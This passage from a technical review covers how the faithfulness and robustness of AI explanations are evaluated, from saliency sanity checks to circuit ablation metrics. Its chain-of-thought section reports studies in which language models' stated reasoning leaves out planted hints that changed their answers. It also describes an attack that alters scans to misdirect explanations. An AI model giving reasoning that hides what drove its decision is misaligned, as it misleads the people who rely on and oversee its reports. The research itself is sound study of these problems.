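Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, left the inputs alone and damaged the model instead. If a method answered "steady income" whatever formula the bank used, it could not be explaining the formula. They ran two checks of this kind on image classifiers:

- In the model test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after.
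- In the data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same in the model test even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that traces outlines without using a model. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. A bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs were kept, however, the correlation with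 the original map fell to zero almost at once.

For a few years many people treated these checks as a way to choose between methods. The objections since then fall on nearly every part of the procedure. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, begin with how the two maps are compared. A common measure of similarity, SSIM, contains the factor

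(2c + k) / (a + b + k)

where a and b are the variances of the two maps in some small area, c is their covariance, and k is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is tiny and the maps count as very different, which in this check is the best result. A method can therefore improve its score by being noisier, and gradients of deep networks are noisy.

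Their other objection is that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a network discard the applicant's postcode, the output can't depend on it, whatever random weights we put in the layers above. A faithful attribution therefore gives the postcode a score of zero before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also tested a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. After they randomised a layer, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with its original scores. The model had changed less than the test assumes, so its explanation should also change less.

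They also blurred parts of the image and recorded the effect on the output. They report that Guided Backprop, which fails the randomisation checks, clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test. The two kinds of test therefore disagree, but this doesn't show which one to believe, because an image with blurred patches may also be unfamiliar to the model.

The result of the check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments with images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed there, so the check gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified reacted to random weights, which agrees with the original results.

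Randomisation checks are still useful as a warning sign. If the model's outputs have changed drastically and the explanation hasn't, someone should find out why. But the size of the change in the explanation doesn't measure faithfulness, since an explanation made of random numbers would score very well.

### Consistency between images and between metrics

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether faithfulness metrics are reliable, as a valid metric must be. They did not try to establish validity itself, because they had no true saliency maps to compare with. They trained one network to 86% accuracy on small colour photographs in ten categories and made maps with four saliency methods and an edge detector. They scored the maps with AOPC and with a faithfulness correlation computed one pixel at a time.

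Their first question was whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They treated the images as if they were examiners marking the same set of candidates, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

α is 1 when the rankings are identical on every image and 0 when they are random. If the rankings differ between images 60% as much as they would by chance, α is 0.4. They also tested whether an image that scores high with one method scores high with the others, and whether two metrics agree on a single method's maps.

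They concluded that the metrics can be unreliable when applied to individual maps, and that they don't all measure the same notion of faithfulness. The scores also depended on details that papers often leave unexplained, such as whether the tester replaces a pixel with the average colour or a random one. A ranking of methods based on these scores may therefore not hold for the next image, which is a problem for anyone who must rely on the explanation of one decision.

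The evidence against the metrics themselves is weaker. A low α might mean that the metric is noisy, but even a perfect metric would get a low α if different methods really were better on different images. Disagreement between metrics is also ambiguous, because they may measure different things, as infidelity with single removals and infidelity with joint removals do on the loan model. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) still uses two of these reliability tests and repeats that reliability is necessary for validity.

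Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, address part of this difficulty by deciding in advance how a good metric should react when their framework, MetaQuantus, disturbs either the input or the model's weights. The metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should change after a severe disturbance but stay roughly the same after a very small one. If a very small disturbance does change them much, the metric is too sensitive to noise. MetaQuantus combines the results into a single number with a maximum of 1, and it doesn't require knowing the true explanations.

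This is a better test than consistency alone, because a metric that gave every explanation the same score would be perfectly consistent but would fail the second requirement. But a metric can meet both requirements and still measure the wrong thing. For example, an infidelity score based on removing one feature at a time could react sensibly to every disturbance and still be a bad guide for someone who wants to know what happens when three features change together. Shanklin and colleagues (2026) make the general point that showing a metric measures some requirement reliably does not show that the requirement is the right one.

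Recent reviews suggest that the practical problem persists. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, cite work on data in tables, the format most lenders use, in which faithfulness results often changed when researchers changed the test settings. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, collect similar findings about the choice of baseline and the order of removal. They warn that someone could choose the settings that make a favoured method win. This would not require falsifying anything, so a score means little unless the settings are reported with it, and preferably they should be fixed before the test.

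### Planting the answer

When a model's true reasons are unknown, one can test explanations on a case where the reasons are known. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) lists three ways to get such a ground truth. The tester can explain a transparent model and compare the explanation with the model's inner workings, as we did with the loan formula. The tester can compare explanations with human annotations, such as the region of a photograph that people marked as showing the object. Or the tester can generate artificial data by a known rule, train a model on it, and check whether the explanation recovers the rule.

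Only the first of these gives the truth about the model. Human annotations test only plausibility. A network may recognise a fish partly by the fingers that hold it, and a faithful explanation would then disagree with the annotators. With artificial data, we know the rule we planted in the data, but we have to assume that the model learned it rather than some other pattern that works equally well.

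*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reduces this uncertainty by using images that each contain a digit and a shape. The same images can train one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. An explanation method should highlight the digit for the first model and the shape for the second. If it highlights the same object for both models, and both are accurate, it has missed something. We still know only which object each model must use, not which pixels within it.

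A failure on a planted test is strong evidence against a method, at least for models of that kind. Success is harder to generalise, because the models whose reasons we can know by construction are usually simpler than the ones people most need explained. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create true saliency maps by generating images from rules, but they could do so only with very simple models, and the results didn't match what they later saw with more complex models and datasets.

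### Right about the model or right about the data

Artificial data can also mislead when the model has learned the task perfectly. The standard example comes from Haufe and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose we want to estimate a brain signal z. One sensor picks up the signal plus some interference η, and a second sensor picks up only the interference:

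x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The signal and the interference are independent. The best model recovers the signal exactly by subtracting the second reading from the first, f = x₁ − x₂ = z. If the signal is 1 and the interference is 2, the readings are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley attribution is (3, −2). The second sensor gets a large attribution although its reading alone contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it suppresses the noise in another feature. A neuroscientist who took the attribution as a map of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the area under the second sensor takes part in the task.

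One reply is that the attribution is faithful to the model. Resetting x₂ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3, as an attribution of −2 implies. The second sensor also improves accuracy. If z and η both have a variance of 1, the best estimate from the first sensor alone is x₁/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 0 with both sensors. An explanation that left out x₂ would misdescribe how the model works.

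Haufe and colleagues' remedy for linear models is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features and rescale. Here the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the weights (1, −1) become (1, 0). From this the neuroscientist can correctly conclude that only the first sensor carries the signal. But the
result is wrong as a description of the model, because it implies that x₂ could be ignored. So no single set of numbers is right for both purposes, and a benchmark that marks x₂ as "irrelevant" will penalise methods for describing the model accurately.

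This mistake is easy to make. To validate ROAR, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features. Only 4 contained the signal, but all 16 shared a source of noise. For what they considered the worst possible explanation, they ranked the 12 features without signal as the most important. Removing those features without retraining quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy, and they took this as proof that tests without retraining reward wrong explanations. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the 4 informative features.

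But the 12 features are suppressors. A least-squares model will generally give them weights that help cancel the shared noise, so removing them does damage the model. After retraining, the new model can cancel the noise by combining the 4 remaining features, and its accuracy recovers. On this reading, the toy experiment supports a different conclusion from the one originally drawn from it. The test without retraining correctly detected that the original model relied on the 12 features, while ROAR correctly showed that the task doesn't require them. The ImageNet experiment remains good evidence that strange inputs can lower accuracy on their own.

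### What complete and linear attributions cannot show

Even an attribution that is fully correct about the model may not answer the reader's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove this for a large class of methods. They assume that the method is complete, meaning it has the adding-up property of Shapley values, though the baseline may be an average over many inputs. They also assume that it is linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution comes from its own function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Finally, they assume that the model comes from a moderately rich class, whose members can bend in different ways in different regions, as neural networks can.

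The reader sees the attribution and wants to infer how the model behaves near the input, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. The theorem shows that no rule for drawing this inference from the attribution is better than guessing in the worst case. Each rule has a rate of detecting the behaviour when it is present and a rate of ruling it out when it is absent. When each rate is measured on the model least favourable to it, the two add up to at most 1, which is also the total for a coin toss.

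The main step of the argument can be shown with one feature. Suppose two banks score applicants by income alone, and the baseline is an income of 20,000, which scores 0.2 at both. At the first bank, the score rises steadily, passing 0.8 at 50,000. At the second, it climbs to 0.9 at 45,000 and then falls, passing 0.8 at 50,000. For an applicant who earns 50,000, completeness requires the attribution to be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 at both banks, but earning another 1,000 would raise her score to 0.82 at the first and lower it to 0.78 at the second. Averaging over many baseline incomes doesn't fix this, because we can reshape the curves far from 50,000 until the averages match. With more features, linearity extends the same construction to each one.

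Both attributions of 0.6 correctly describe the difference from the baseline. The theorem is about using that difference to infer what would happen if the input changed slightly, which people do whenever they treat an attribution as advice on how to get a loan. It is also a worst-case result and doesn't show how often real networks behave like the second bank, so complete and linear attributions may still be informative about many models in practice.

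Restricting the models removes the obstacle. If the score is known to be a straight line in income, an attribution of 0.6 over 30,000 implies a rise of 0.02 for each extra 1,000. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that are not complete. One of these, the plain gradient, shows the effect of a very small change but can fail for a larger one. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. At either bank, scoring the same applicant with an income of 51,000 would show whether the extra 1,000 helps.

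## Faithfulness of a language model's stated reasoning and of circuit explanations

If the bank replaced its formula with a language model, a loan officer could ask the model for its reasons. Many language models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is easy to read, but the removal-based metrics can't score it directly. They need a set of features to remove or a number for each feature, and a sentence such as "her finances look stable" contains neither.

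A model processes its chain of thought while producing the answer, so the text may help cause the answer as well as describe its causes, whereas an attribution comes after the output and can't affect it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and different explanations when run twice on the same input. A single run is therefore weak evidence for or against an explanation.

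A circuit explanation is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour. Two networks could give identical outputs on every input and still work differently inside, so to settle such a claim the tester has to intervene on the parts themselves rather than only remove input features.

### Adding a hint

Suppose the language model approves our applicant. We then add a sentence to her file, "The branch manager expects a refusal". The model now refuses her, and its stated reasoning mentions only her low savings. The added sentence changed the decision, so the stated reasoning omits one of the decision's causes.

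Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 by adding cues, such as suggested answers, to prompts. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from the standard test collections MMLU and GPQA, and measured how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. By Young's account, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it. With further training that rewarded only correct final answers, the rates rose modestly and then levelled off.

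Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The share of influential hints acknowledged in the reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was also higher for hints that gave someone's opinion (53.9%) than for those that referred to an earlier answer by the model (35.5%).

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 chains of thought in three ways. The first was a keyword search, and the second added a panel of three language models for the cases the search missed. In the third, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

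| Model tested | Keywords | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Many of the disagreements involve reasoning that mentions a professor's suggestion, describes the analysis as independent, and arrives at the professor's answer. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 usually doesn't. Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better for judging an explanation, because the model switched to the hinted answer in every case in the sample, which makes the claim of independent analysis doubtful. The looser one may be enough for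 a reviewer who only wants to know that a hint was there. These cases have no human labels to check either reading against.

A hint test can prove only that a model's stated reasoning is incomplete. It does so when repeated runs confirm that the hint changes the answer and the reasoning leaves the hint out. The stated reasons may still be true, since our applicant's low savings may have counted too. Mentioning the hint doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful either, because it could omit other causes that nobody planted. A single changed answer proves even less, because adding any sentence can sometimes change an answer. The test also yields fewer usable cases as models improve, since it needs hints that mislead them.

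### Shortening or altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning instead of the question. They cut Claude models' chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them, and then let the model answer. The answers depended on this reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

*CASE* (2026) defines two tests in which a greater effect of the chain of thought on the answer counts as a sign of greater faithfulness. The filler-token score is the share of questions on which the answer changes when dots replace the entire chain of thought. In early answering, the tester gives the model none of its reasoning, then the first sentence, then the first two and so on, and records its answer each time. If the answer is "refuse" from the second of five sentences onwards, the last three made no difference to it.

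These tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, but an explanation can be accurate even when the answer doesn't depend on it. A model that can add 17 and 25 without writing anything down will answer 42 however we change its written working, yet the working may still describe the method it used. Conversely, if the manager's sentence leads the model to write a harsh assessment of the applicant's savings, and that assessment leads to the refusal, the refusal depends heavily on the text even though the text omits the manager's role.

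Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured this second pattern. They split the effect of a hint on the probability p of the hinted answer into two parts:

direct effect = p(hinted question, old reasoning) − p(original question, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, new reasoning) − p(original question, old reasoning)

The model wrote the old reasoning without the hint and the new reasoning with it. If the three probabilities were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the direct effect would be 0.2 and the indirect effect 0.4, so most of the hint's influence would pass through the written reasoning. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models and all three datasets in the main experiment, although the new reasoning never mentioned the hint.

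Zaman and Srivastava also took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and scored them with other tests. In many settings, more than 20% of them passed the filler-token test, and in one setting up to 60% did. A third test makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the chains of thought that could be scored this way passed. They conclude that much of the reasoning that fails the hint test is incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a fair correction to the claim that such reasoning has no effect on the answer. But an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her gains little from learning that a misleading text influenced the decision.

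Their other argument for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought per question and found that, with the professor hint, one model had a probability of about 0.9 of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign that the model had lacked room to report the hint. However, a model that mentions the hint at random in 13% of its attempts would also reach about 0.89 (1 − 0.87¹⁶). They reply that the probability barely rose with more attempts for two other types of hint, but chance would produce the same result if mentions of those hints are very rare.

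Researchers have compared these tests with expert labels to find out which is right. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports the agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On logic questions answered by four models, early answering scored between −0.15 and 0.13, and inserting mistakes scored between 0.06 and 0.30. This agreement is poor, but the labels may be wrong as well as the tests. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues that people can't judge whether a text reflects the computation of a network with billions of learned numbers. A newer approach uses tasks whose correct output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have performed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on such tests, warns that both kinds of ground truth remain tied to particular tasks.

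### Predicting the model's other answers

A faithful explanation of one decision should help an observer predict the model's decisions on similar inputs. Counterfactual simulatability tests this without examining what happened inside the model. If the language model really refused our applicant because her savings were low, an observer who knows this should expect it to approve her with higher savings.

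Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a score. A predictor sees the original case, the model's answer and a similar case, and guesses the model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised simulatability gain is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%, because they removed a third of its errors. A negative gain means that the explanations made its predictions less accurate overall.

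The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, drawn mostly from real tables about patients, employees and bank customers. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, and five other language models acted as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

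These gains show that the explanations carry information about the model's behaviour, but not where that information comes from. To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and across the five families the replacements kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a sensible account of the case that any capable model could write. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the small but consistent remainder, which they attribute to a model's privileged access to its own workings.

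Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two small models to predict the effects of edits to a prompt, and a model trained to predict the other's behaviour did as well as one trained to predict its own. Their study also uses real user prompts instead of tables and planted hints. An automated investigator looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and runs the model 30 times on each version. In one case, a model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

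With these verified edits, Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that describe a network's activations, the numbers its parts pass to each other. A strong language model predicted whether each edit would change the behaviour, with or without a tool's description. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's output stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Earlier studies had found the same kinds of tools useful on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk but, as with hints, success on planted causes did not carry over to natural ones.

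The model can also propose the edit itself, and anyone can then check whether the edit changes its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models' edits do so more often. Asking a model to build the edit around a rationale made its edits smaller and more plausible, in that they were closer to what people would choose, but less faithful, because they were less likely to change the answer.

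### Circuits: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is a small set of a network's parts, such as neurons, that someone proposes as the mechanism behind one behaviour. For example, the behaviour could be continuing "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", scored by how much more probability the model gives to "are". To test a circuit, researchers ablate every other part of the network, which means replacing its activations with uninformative values, and measure how much of the score remains.

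The raw score is hard to interpret, because even a network with all its parts ablated may prefer "are" slightly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore uses a normalised formula:

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score of empty circuit) / (score of full model − score of empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the network with everything ablated. If the circuit scores 3.3, the empty circuit 0.5 and the full model 4.0, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8.

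Completeness reverses the test by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit contains the whole mechanism, the score should fall to that of the empty circuit. On the same normalised scale, a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness values are better. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete when the network has backups. If either of two parts can produce the full score alone, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst value, because the other part still produces the full score when the circuit is ablated.

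*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found signs of such backups in a small language model. Of 16 circuits with 20 neurons each, 14 reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 of the 16.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary parts. Without this requirement, the whole network would qualify, since it is perfectly faithful and complete. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures minimality as the share of the network's connections that the circuit uses. It also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit does better than all 100. This rules out luck, but a circuit can beat random ones and still miss much of the mechanism.

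### How ablation changes the value

The formula doesn't specify what replaces an ablated part. Suppose a toy network has two parts, P and Q, whose outputs add up to the score. On our prompt, P gives 2.8 and Q gives 1.2, for a total of 4.0. P averages 0 and Q averages 0.5 over many prompts. On one other prompt, P gives −0.3 and Q gives 0.9. We test the circuit that consists of P alone.

| Replacement for an ablated part | Circuit | Empty circuit | Faithfulness |
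|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.8 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Its average over many prompts | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Its output on the other prompt | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.91 |

None of these values is a mistake. Replacing Q with its average treats the 0.5 it usually contributes as background, while replacing it with zero counts that 0.5 as missing from the circuit. Choosing a baseline for an attribution poses the same problem.

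The reference point must also be measured with the same components left intact as in the test. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) never ablates the attention heads or the early layers when it scores a circuit of neurons, but it ablates them all for the empty circuit it uses as a reference. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above 0, because the intact components still contribute to the score. If those components could reach 1.9 alone in our first example, the fairer value would be (3.3 − 1.9)/(4.0 − 1.9), or about 0.67 instead of 0.8.

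Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies how a model learns a modified form of addition from examples, three kinds of ablation gave identical results. But the choice changes results often enough that *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports results for several ablation methods. It cites evidence that relying on a single faithfulness metric can reverse the ranking of methods.

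### Benchmarks for circuits

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, addresses two other choices, the size of the circuit and what counts as success. It compares circuit-finding methods by computing faithfulness at several circuit sizes and plotting the values as a curve. CPR, the area under the curve, rewards circuits that perform the task well. CMD, the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, penalises any difference from the full model.

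CPR and CMD can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1 if the excluded parts were working against the answer. Suppose one method's circuits score 1.2 at every size tested and another's score 0.9. The first method has the better CPR (1.2 against 0.9) but the worse CMD (0.2 against 0.1, where lower is better). Someone who wants to explain the model should prefer CMD, since a circuit that outperforms the model omits something the model does.

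Other benchmarks, such as InterpBench, provide networks with a known mechanism, so researchers can test the faithfulness score itself. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edited known circuits to create rivals of equal size, ranked them by faithfulness, and compared the ranking with how well each reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. On one InterpBench task, the faithfulness score misordered 4.5% of rival pairs when activations from other prompts replaced the ablated ones, 9.9% with averages and 18.2% with zeros. The known circuit always scored higher than its rivals on that task, but elsewhere some rivals outscored it despite reproducing much less of the model's behaviour.

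Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, also replaces activations inside the circuit, using activations from other inputs that should give the same result if the explanation is right. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports early results in which even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to meet than average ablation. So a circuit may score high on the usual test even if the explanation of what its parts do is wrong.

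### How far both meet the four criteria

Circuit explanations come closer than stated reasoning to meeting the first two criteria, a clear analysis and a formal definition. Once researchers have fixed the behaviour, the score and the replacement values, "these parts are enough" is a definite claim with a formula. Stated reasoning has formulas only for separate tests of whether the text discloses a cause, whether the answer depends on the text, and whether the text helps with prediction. Moshkovitz and colleagues count such notions of faithfulness among several incompatible ones in the literature.

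The third criterion, having algorithms that achieve the property, is hard to meet for both. For stated reasoning, Lyu and colleagues have the model translate a question into a program, which ordinary software then runs. The program is faithful by construction, but the method works only for questions that can be written as code. Training a model to give better explanations is more general, but the gains may be narrow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise warns that training towards one faithfulness metric may not improve the others. For circuits, training sets most of the connections in the weight-sparse networks to zero, so that the remaining mechanisms are small enough to trace. This makes new networks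 easier to explain, but not those already in use, and the researchers who built the weight-sparse networks describe their circuits as far from maximally faithful.

Stated reasoning and circuit explanations both meet the fourth criterion, having metrics for faithfulness, but those metrics support narrower claims than the word "faithful" suggests. A bank could test today whether a manager's remark changes its language model's decisions without appearing in the model's stated reasons, or whether those reasons help a reviewer predict other decisions. For a circuit, it could measure how much of one behaviour remains after a specified kind of ablation. No current test could certify that the reasons given to an applicant are the full and true reasons for the decision.

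## Robustness: how much an explanation changes when little else does

An explanation is robust if it changes little when the input or the model changes slightly, or when the random seed changes. This matters because people reuse explanations. An applicant who learns that the bank refused her because of low savings will expect the same reason next month, when her income is slightly higher. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) warn in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that an explanation of a single point may be so brittle that it gives a false sense of understanding.

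### Unstable explanations of stable models

A model is robust if small changes to the input barely affect its output, but its explanations may still change a lot. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made a nearly invisible change to a photograph of a dog. The classifier predicted the same breed with almost the same probability (0.7307 instead of 0.7308), but the saliency map looked very different. Explanations can also be stable when the model is not. An explanation method that always gives "postcode" as the reason is perfectly stable, even if the model's decisions flip at every small change.

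Unstable explanations can be dangerous when someone exploits them. Subhash and colleagues describe a warning by Ghorbani and colleagues that an attacker could invisibly alter a medical scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the explanation points away from the tumour.

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* names a shift in the data as the test of robustness, but this test is hard to interpret for explanations. After a large shift, the model's reasons may have changed, and then the explanation should change too. The standard metrics avoid this problem by using only inputs close to the original, and some also require that the inputs receive the same predicted class.

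### The main formulas

Write E(x) for the attribution at x, and ‖·‖ for the length of a difference (the square root of the sum of squares). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure how far the explanation moves per unit of change in the input:

local Lipschitz estimate = max over x′ near x of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The name comes from Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Lower values of the estimate are better, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give no ideal value and use it only to compare methods.

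For features that can't change by small amounts, they compare x only with nearby real records. In the loan model, the closest neighbours of (1,1,1) each lack one feature. Removing savings changes the Shapley attribution from (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0, 0.1), a distance of 0.22. Removing the postcode moves it by 0.1, and removing income moves it by 0.41. But the applicant without income is refused, so a test that compares only applicants who get the same decision would give 0.22, the larger of the other two distances.

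Yeh and colleagues leave out the division:

max-sensitivity = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖

The difference matters when an explanation jumps. Suppose an attribution switches from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.4) at a distance of 0.001 from x. The max-sensitivity is 0.28, but the Lipschitz estimate is at least 283. Such jumps are normal for gradients of many neural networks, because these networks are piecewise linear and their slope changes abruptly where two pieces meet. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do. Bhatt and colleagues proposed averaging over the neighbourhood instead of taking the maximum, so that isolated points don't determine the score.

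Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that these formulas assume the model behaves alike on similar inputs. A network can reach the same class by different internal routes, and a faithful explanation should then differ. Their relative stability measures divide the percentage change in the attribution by one of three quantities:

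- the percentage change in the input
- the percentage change in the network's internal representation of the input
- the change in its raw output scores

High values mean instability. Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods on credit, bail and income data, using 100 test points per dataset and 50 altered copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input, did best on the second and third measures, by 12.7% on average. Percentages make methods with different scales comparable, but they count a rise in a feature's attribution from 0.001 to 0.002 as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

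Someone who reads only the top of the list may prefer top-k overlap, the number of features that are among the k highest-ranked both before and after the change. Top-k overlap and the distances can rank the same changes differently. If (0.40, 0.21, 0.20) becomes (0.40, 0.20, 0.21), the attribution moves by only 0.014, but the top-2 overlap drops from two to one. If (0.9, 0.1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the attribution moves by 0.51, but the top-2 overlap stays at two.

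### A correct explanation can score badly

The one-feature model f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) is a straight line with a small, fast ripple. Its gradient, used here as the explanation, is 1 + cos(100x), which is 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.0314. Between these points, the input and output each change by only 0.0314, while the explanation changes by 2, about 64 times as much.

Both gradients are correct, because at 0 the ripple rises as fast as the line, and at 0.0314 it falls as fast as the line rises. An explanation of 1 at both points would be perfectly robust and would describe the trend well, but it would be wrong about the effect of a very small step from either point. Relative stability doesn't fix this problem. When measured against the change in output, the score at 0 is a 100% change in the explanation divided by 0.0314, or about 32. At 0.0314 the score is undefined, because the formula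 divides by a gradient of zero.

Real networks can have the same problem. Subhash and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and colleagues suggesting that the gradient can change direction sharply even among inputs that receive exactly the same output. They also cite Tan and Tian's proof that robust models yield more robust explanations. One remedy is to train a smoother model, but this doesn't help anyone who has to explain a model already in use.

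Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation's purpose determines whether it should be more stable than the model it explains. An engineer debugging the model needs an exact trace from output to input, including artefacts, which means the values 2 and 0. Someone who wants to understand the model and the phenomenon behind it needs the aspects that stay relevant throughout a neighbourhood, so 1 is the better answer.

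### Why sampling gives only a lower bound

Most of these formulas contain a maximum over infinitely many inputs. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw inputs at random and keep the largest value. Yeh and colleagues drew 50 points, changing each pixel by at most 0.1. The result is a lower bound, because no sampled value can exceed the true maximum. In the ripple example, the point 0.0314 gives a ratio of 64, but 0.0233 gives 72.5. If an explanation changes sharply in only 1% of a neighbourhood, 50 random points will miss that part 61% of the time.

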